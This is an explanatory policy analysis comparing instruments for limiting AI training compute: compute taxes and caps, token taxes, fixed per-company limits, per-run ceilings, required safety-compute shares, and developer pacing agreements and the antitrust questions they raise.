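A cap fixes total use but leaves the price uncertain, and a tax does the reverse. In the example with one large developer and four small ones, a cap of 20 units and a tax of 5.2 per unit have the same result if the regulator knows what compute is worth to developers. The table shows what happens if every developer values each unit 2 less or 2 more than the regulator expected.

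| | Values 2 lower | As expected | Values 2 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 20 units | Price 3.2 | Price 5.2 | Price 7.2 |
| Tax of 5.2 per unit | Use 10 | Use 20 | Use 30 |

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which error costs society more. His answer compares how fast the value of another unit falls as developers use more (b) with how fast the harm from another unit rises (d). If both change at a steady rate and values turn out θ higher or lower than expected, then

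advantage of the tax over the cap = θ² × (b − d) / (2b²).

The tax is better when d is smaller than b. In the example, b is 0.2, because total use falls by 5 units when the price rises by 1.

If every unit does 5.2 of harm regardless of total use, so that d is 0, the best total after values rise by 2 is 30. The tax produces that total, while the cap stops use at 20 and wastes ½ × 2 × 10 = 10. If instead the harm from another unit is 5.2 at a total of 20 and grows by 1 with each further unit, the best total after the same rise in values is only 21.7. The cap is slightly too tight and wastes 1.7, but the tax lets use reach 30, where the last unit does 15.2 of harm, and wastes 41.7.

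For a scheme to save energy, a tax fits better than a cap, except where a local grid is close to its limit. One more kilowatt-hour does about the same damage however much developers have already used, so an unexpectedly high price is a worse error than excess use. If a scheme is meant to slow development and danger rises steeply beyond some level of capability, excess use is the worse error, which favours a cap. But nobody has measured how harm rises with training compute, and better algorithms change that relationship every year.

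If the government wants money for safety work, unexpectedly high use would raise tax revenue from 104 to 156. If it only wants information, it needs neither instrument.

A tax suits an industry with few developers because none of them can change the rate through its own purchases or buy up compute rights to hold back rivals. Its main weakness is that demand for compute grows quickly, and a fixed rate lets use grow with it. If every developer wanted four times as much compute at each price, total use under a tax of 5.2 would be 80 units. Keeping use at 20 units would require a tax of 9, and the four small developers would then use nothing. A legislature is unlikely to revise a tax often enough to keep up with demand, so the law would have to let the authority adjust the rate within stated limits.

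### Taxes on FLOP and on tokens

A FLOP tax charges developers for the operations they perform. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a tax of $0.7 million per 10²⁴ FLOP would have doubled the computing cost of training.

In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) prefer a token tax, a surcharge on running finished models for customers. At a rate of 10%, a company that billed $1 million for tokens would owe the government $100,000. The tax would apply only to final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. Compute providers would first check the token counts from outside the model. If that failed, they would apply a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort they would audit the model from inside.

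Irwin and colleagues want to replace the revenue governments would lose if AI displaced workers, and to let countries without data centres tax the AI their residents use. They rate both a FLOP tax and a token tax as easy to audit, but consider the FLOP tax a high risk to innovation and the token tax a low one. These ratings are judgements, not measurements from taxes in operation.

A token tax is a poor way to slow development because it leaves training untaxed. Developers can use many of the same chips for training and for serving customers, so the tax makes research more attractive than serving customers. Tokens are also an awkward unit to tax, because the same sentence contains a different number of tokens depending on the model and the language. Irwin and colleagues therefore want separate rates for different families of models.

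In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) give three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harm, to share out its costs and gains, and to pay for oversight. They also see a political advantage in the United States, where Congress can pass tax bills with a simple majority through the budget reconciliation process, while other bills often need a supermajority in the Senate.

Faivre and Cen describe two other AI taxes. Virginia lawmakers approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in shares. Electricity use is easy to measure, but it is hard to determine how much of it is for AI. Faivre and Cen ask, for example, whether to count the electricity used to generate search results, which indirectly produce training data. They also warn that companies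 may move their computing to places with lower taxes. A tax on about ten developers' annual compute totals would reduce both problems if it applied wherever they trained their models.

Taxing compute does not necessarily make developers more careful. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which developers divide the compute they buy between safety and performance. A general tax raises the cost of both. Suppose a developer uses 90 units for performance and 10 for safety, and a tax makes it give up 20 units. If it cuts both in proportion, its safety compute falls to 8 units. If it is afraid of losing the race, it may cut all 10 units of safety compute first. Exempting safety compute from the tax would avoid this but, as with allowances, would reward developers for labelling performance compute as safety compute.

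### Limits that developers cannot trade

In the example, equal limits of 4 units lose 14.4 of a possible total value of 158.4, or about 9%. A market with equal free allowances usually does better. It loses 0.9 when the large developer tries to exclude its rivals and 8.0 when trading costs 2 per unit. These losses don't include the cost of running a registry and auctions.

The 9% loss also depends on how much the developers differ. The large developer values its first unit at 6 more than a small developer does. If that gap doubled to 12, the loss would quadruple to 57.6, about a quarter of the total value.

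The regulator can avoid most of the loss by negotiating a separate limit with each company. With limits of 8 for the large developer and 3 for each small one, the loss would be only 0.4. Developers will exaggerate their needs, but moderate errors in the limits are tolerable. If the large developer obtained a limit of 12 by exaggerating and left the others with 2 each, the loss would be 6.4, still less than half the loss under equal limits.

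When a regulator sets fixed limits, favouritism is a bigger danger than inaccuracy, because a developer can lobby in private for extra compute that it would have to pay for in an auction. The regulator should therefore publish its method for setting the limits and revise them all on the same date. New companies also need a guaranteed way to get a limit, because they can't buy one from an existing developer.

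Compliance with fixed limits is easier to check than compliance with tradable allowances. An inspector has to compare a developer's annual compute use with its limit, but doesn't have to trace trades. If the developer's chips could not exceed the limit even at full speed all year, the inspector doesn't need utilisation records. Fixed limits also prevent developers from buying compute rights to keep them from rivals.

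### One ceiling for every training run

A ceiling on each training run restricts the size of individual models, which a tax or a cap on annual totals does only indirectly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide system to block runs above a ceiling. It would combine restrictions built into chips, tracking of chips and their users, and limits on production and exports.

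The ceiling that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would have to fall as algorithms improve. An expert panel would lower it when a model reached a given level on a broad set of tests with less compute than the previous best. If a result that once took 10²⁵ FLOP now took half as much, the panel might halve the ceiling. Al Ramiah and colleagues also want a large safety margin because such tests are imprecise. They concede that some enforcement tools, especially changes to chips, are not ready. A national authority could start without them by requiring notice before large runs and inspecting the sites.

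The reach of a compute cap depends on both its threshold and its definition of a FLOP. A draft treaty for a global cap would ban the development and use of models above 10²⁴ FLOP and require safeguards from 10²¹ FLOP. The ban would outlaw many existing models, which took more than ten times that much compute. However, the draft defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers. Developers now train largely with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so on a literal reading the ban would miss most of the compute it was meant to cover.

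A limit on compute per run also leaves total compute unlimited. It makes sense if the government fears a single very powerful model, but it does little to save energy or slow research on algorithms.

### Required shares for safety or customers

A required share controls how a developer divides its compute, whatever the total. *How to Pace the US Frontier*, the AI Futures Project's August 2026 plan for domestic rules, which is separate from Plan A, proposed minimum shares for customers and for transparent safety research. IFP, an American think tank, would give developers an incentive to move resources from the risky activities to customers or to safety only if automated AI research passed a risk threshold.

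Required shares do not slow a growing industry for long. If a developer has to cut capability research from 50% to 40% of its compute, but its total compute doubles every six months, its research compute returns to its old level in about two months.

Required shares are also hard to check, because an inspector has to know the purpose of each computing job. Anthropic has estimated that about 6% of its research compute went to safety, but the figure covers one week in 2026 and relies on staff labelling jobs as best they could.

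Extra safety compute has to come from capability research or from customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks which choice reduces risk more for each unit of service that customers lose. The model covers one developer during a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts. At full speed the period lasts 18 months. The developer uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers, and its total compute doubles every six months.

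Progress depends on the square root of research compute. Halving the research share cuts the pace to about 71% at a given date and level of capability, and delays the end of the period by 4.1 months. At any moment, the danger of permanently losing control over AI is

(h + k × pace of progress) × e^(−S).

Here h is the danger from using models at the current level, k is the danger from each step to a stronger model, and S is accumulated safety knowledge. Slower research leaves more time for S to grow before each stronger model arrives, but it also prolongs the danger at each level.

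Gan's regulator minimises the total danger under two conditions. Customers may lose services worth at most 11.5% of what they would have received during the period, and no capability may arrive more than 12 months late. The value of services also depends on the square root of the compute behind them, so if customers bear the whole cost at a constant rate, their share can fall to

45% × (1 − 0.115)² = 35.2%.

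The safety share then rises from 5% to 14.8%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If the developer does most of the safety work early, starting with more than a third of its compute devoted to safety, the probability falls to 51%, because early knowledge protects against all later danger. Letting the regulator slow capability research as well lowers the probability by less than one further percentage point.

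Whether the extra safety compute should come from customers depends mainly on what happens to the research compute after the period ends. If more than 63.5% of all compute can then serve customers, delay harms customers a lot, and taking the compute from them does less harm. Below that level, capability research should contribute too. The answer also changes if the developer uses more than 64% of its compute for capability research. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 imply that at least 73% of its compute spending went to something other than paying customers, and on that basis Gan would take the extra safety compute from capability research. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the research share may be below 64%.

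All of these results depend on an assumed scenario. The 75% and the 18 months are judgements from the AI Futures Project, and Gan assumed the initial compute shares. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead, early safety work cuts it to 14% and the answer about who should pay stays the same. The model includes no rival that responds, and its regulator can see and control how the developer uses its compute. It also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period. If the danger continues afterwards, a similar rule leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99%. The model helps show which facts matter to the choice, but a regulator can't use it to set the required share.

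### Agreements among developers and competition law

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow development until safety research catches up. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, his first step would put independent evaluators inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei also asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing developers could discuss joint limits on their pace. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours.

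They would need a waiver because the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Holland & Knight warn that a joint slowdown could count as an agreement among competitors to restrict output or innovation. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article, adds that the government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them when the article appeared.

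Customers in Florida and California soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow development, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the four plaintiffs say the alleged agreement makes their subscriptions less valuable. They accept that development should slow for safety but object to companies arranging it privately. They still have to prove that the companies made an agreement, because several executives could praise the same essay without agreeing to anything.

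Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, describes similar fears among American competition specialists. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, oppose any exemption and call the request for one a ruse. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said developers did not need to wait for an exemption to begin safety work. The legal question was still open on 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), asked contributors whether a coordinated slowdown was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection.

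An agreement among developers to limit compute would be unstable even if it were legal. With no limit and no charge for compute, the large developer in the example would use 14 units. If all five developers agreed to use 4 units each, it could gain ½ × 10 × 10 = 50 by secretly returning to 14. Its rivals have no power to inspect its data centres or fine it.

Government direction would help with both problems. If a statute sets each developer's limit, the developers obey the regulator and don't need to discuss their plans with each other. The regulator can also inspect and punish them. Informal encouragement is much weaker. The White House Accord that six companies signed in September 2026 commits them to monitoring and audits, but Gan points out that it sets no amount of compute for safety research.

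If legislators grant an exemption, they should restrict it to safety measures and compute limits, exclude prices and customers, and require an official to attend the talks. They should also give smaller developers a say, because the leading developers could otherwise agree on limits that preserve their lead.

Foreign rivals can undermine a domestic slowdown too. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a country that is six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. After two years of a mutual pause, it would need only 5.7 months because its compute has kept growing. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to respond to cheating. Plan A's pause would last five years, but in Gan's illustrative example, countries would have reason to keep such an agreement for about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring cost half as much.

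### Comparing the instruments

| Instrument | Certainty of total compute | Information needed | Risk of exclusion | Ease of checking | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tradable allowances | High | Total use and a demand forecast | High if one developer can hoard | Hard: exact totals and all transfers | From auctions only |
| FLOP tax | Low | How demand responds to price | Low, but hardest on small developers | Hard: exact totals | High |
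| Token tax | None for training | Sales and token counts | Low | Moderate: billing records help | Depends on sales |
| Fixed company limits | High | Each developer's needs, unless limits are equal | Low, except for newcomers | Fairly easy: one total each | None |
| Ceiling per run | Low | The size at which a run becomes dangerous | Low | Moderate: developers may disguise or split runs | None |
| Required shares | None | What counts as safety work | Low | Hard: the purpose of every job | None |
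| Agreement among developers | Low | Rivals' plans | High | Hard without official inspectors | None |

To slow development among five to ten developers, a regulator could start with unequal fixed limits and a ceiling on each run. It would need only the annual totals and advance notices that a reporting regime already collects. A fixed limit of 8 units is the same as 8 free allowances that the developer may not sell, so the regulator could permit trading later without replacing the scheme. It should do so only if developers' needs turn out to differ enough for the gains from trading to exceed the cost of running a market.
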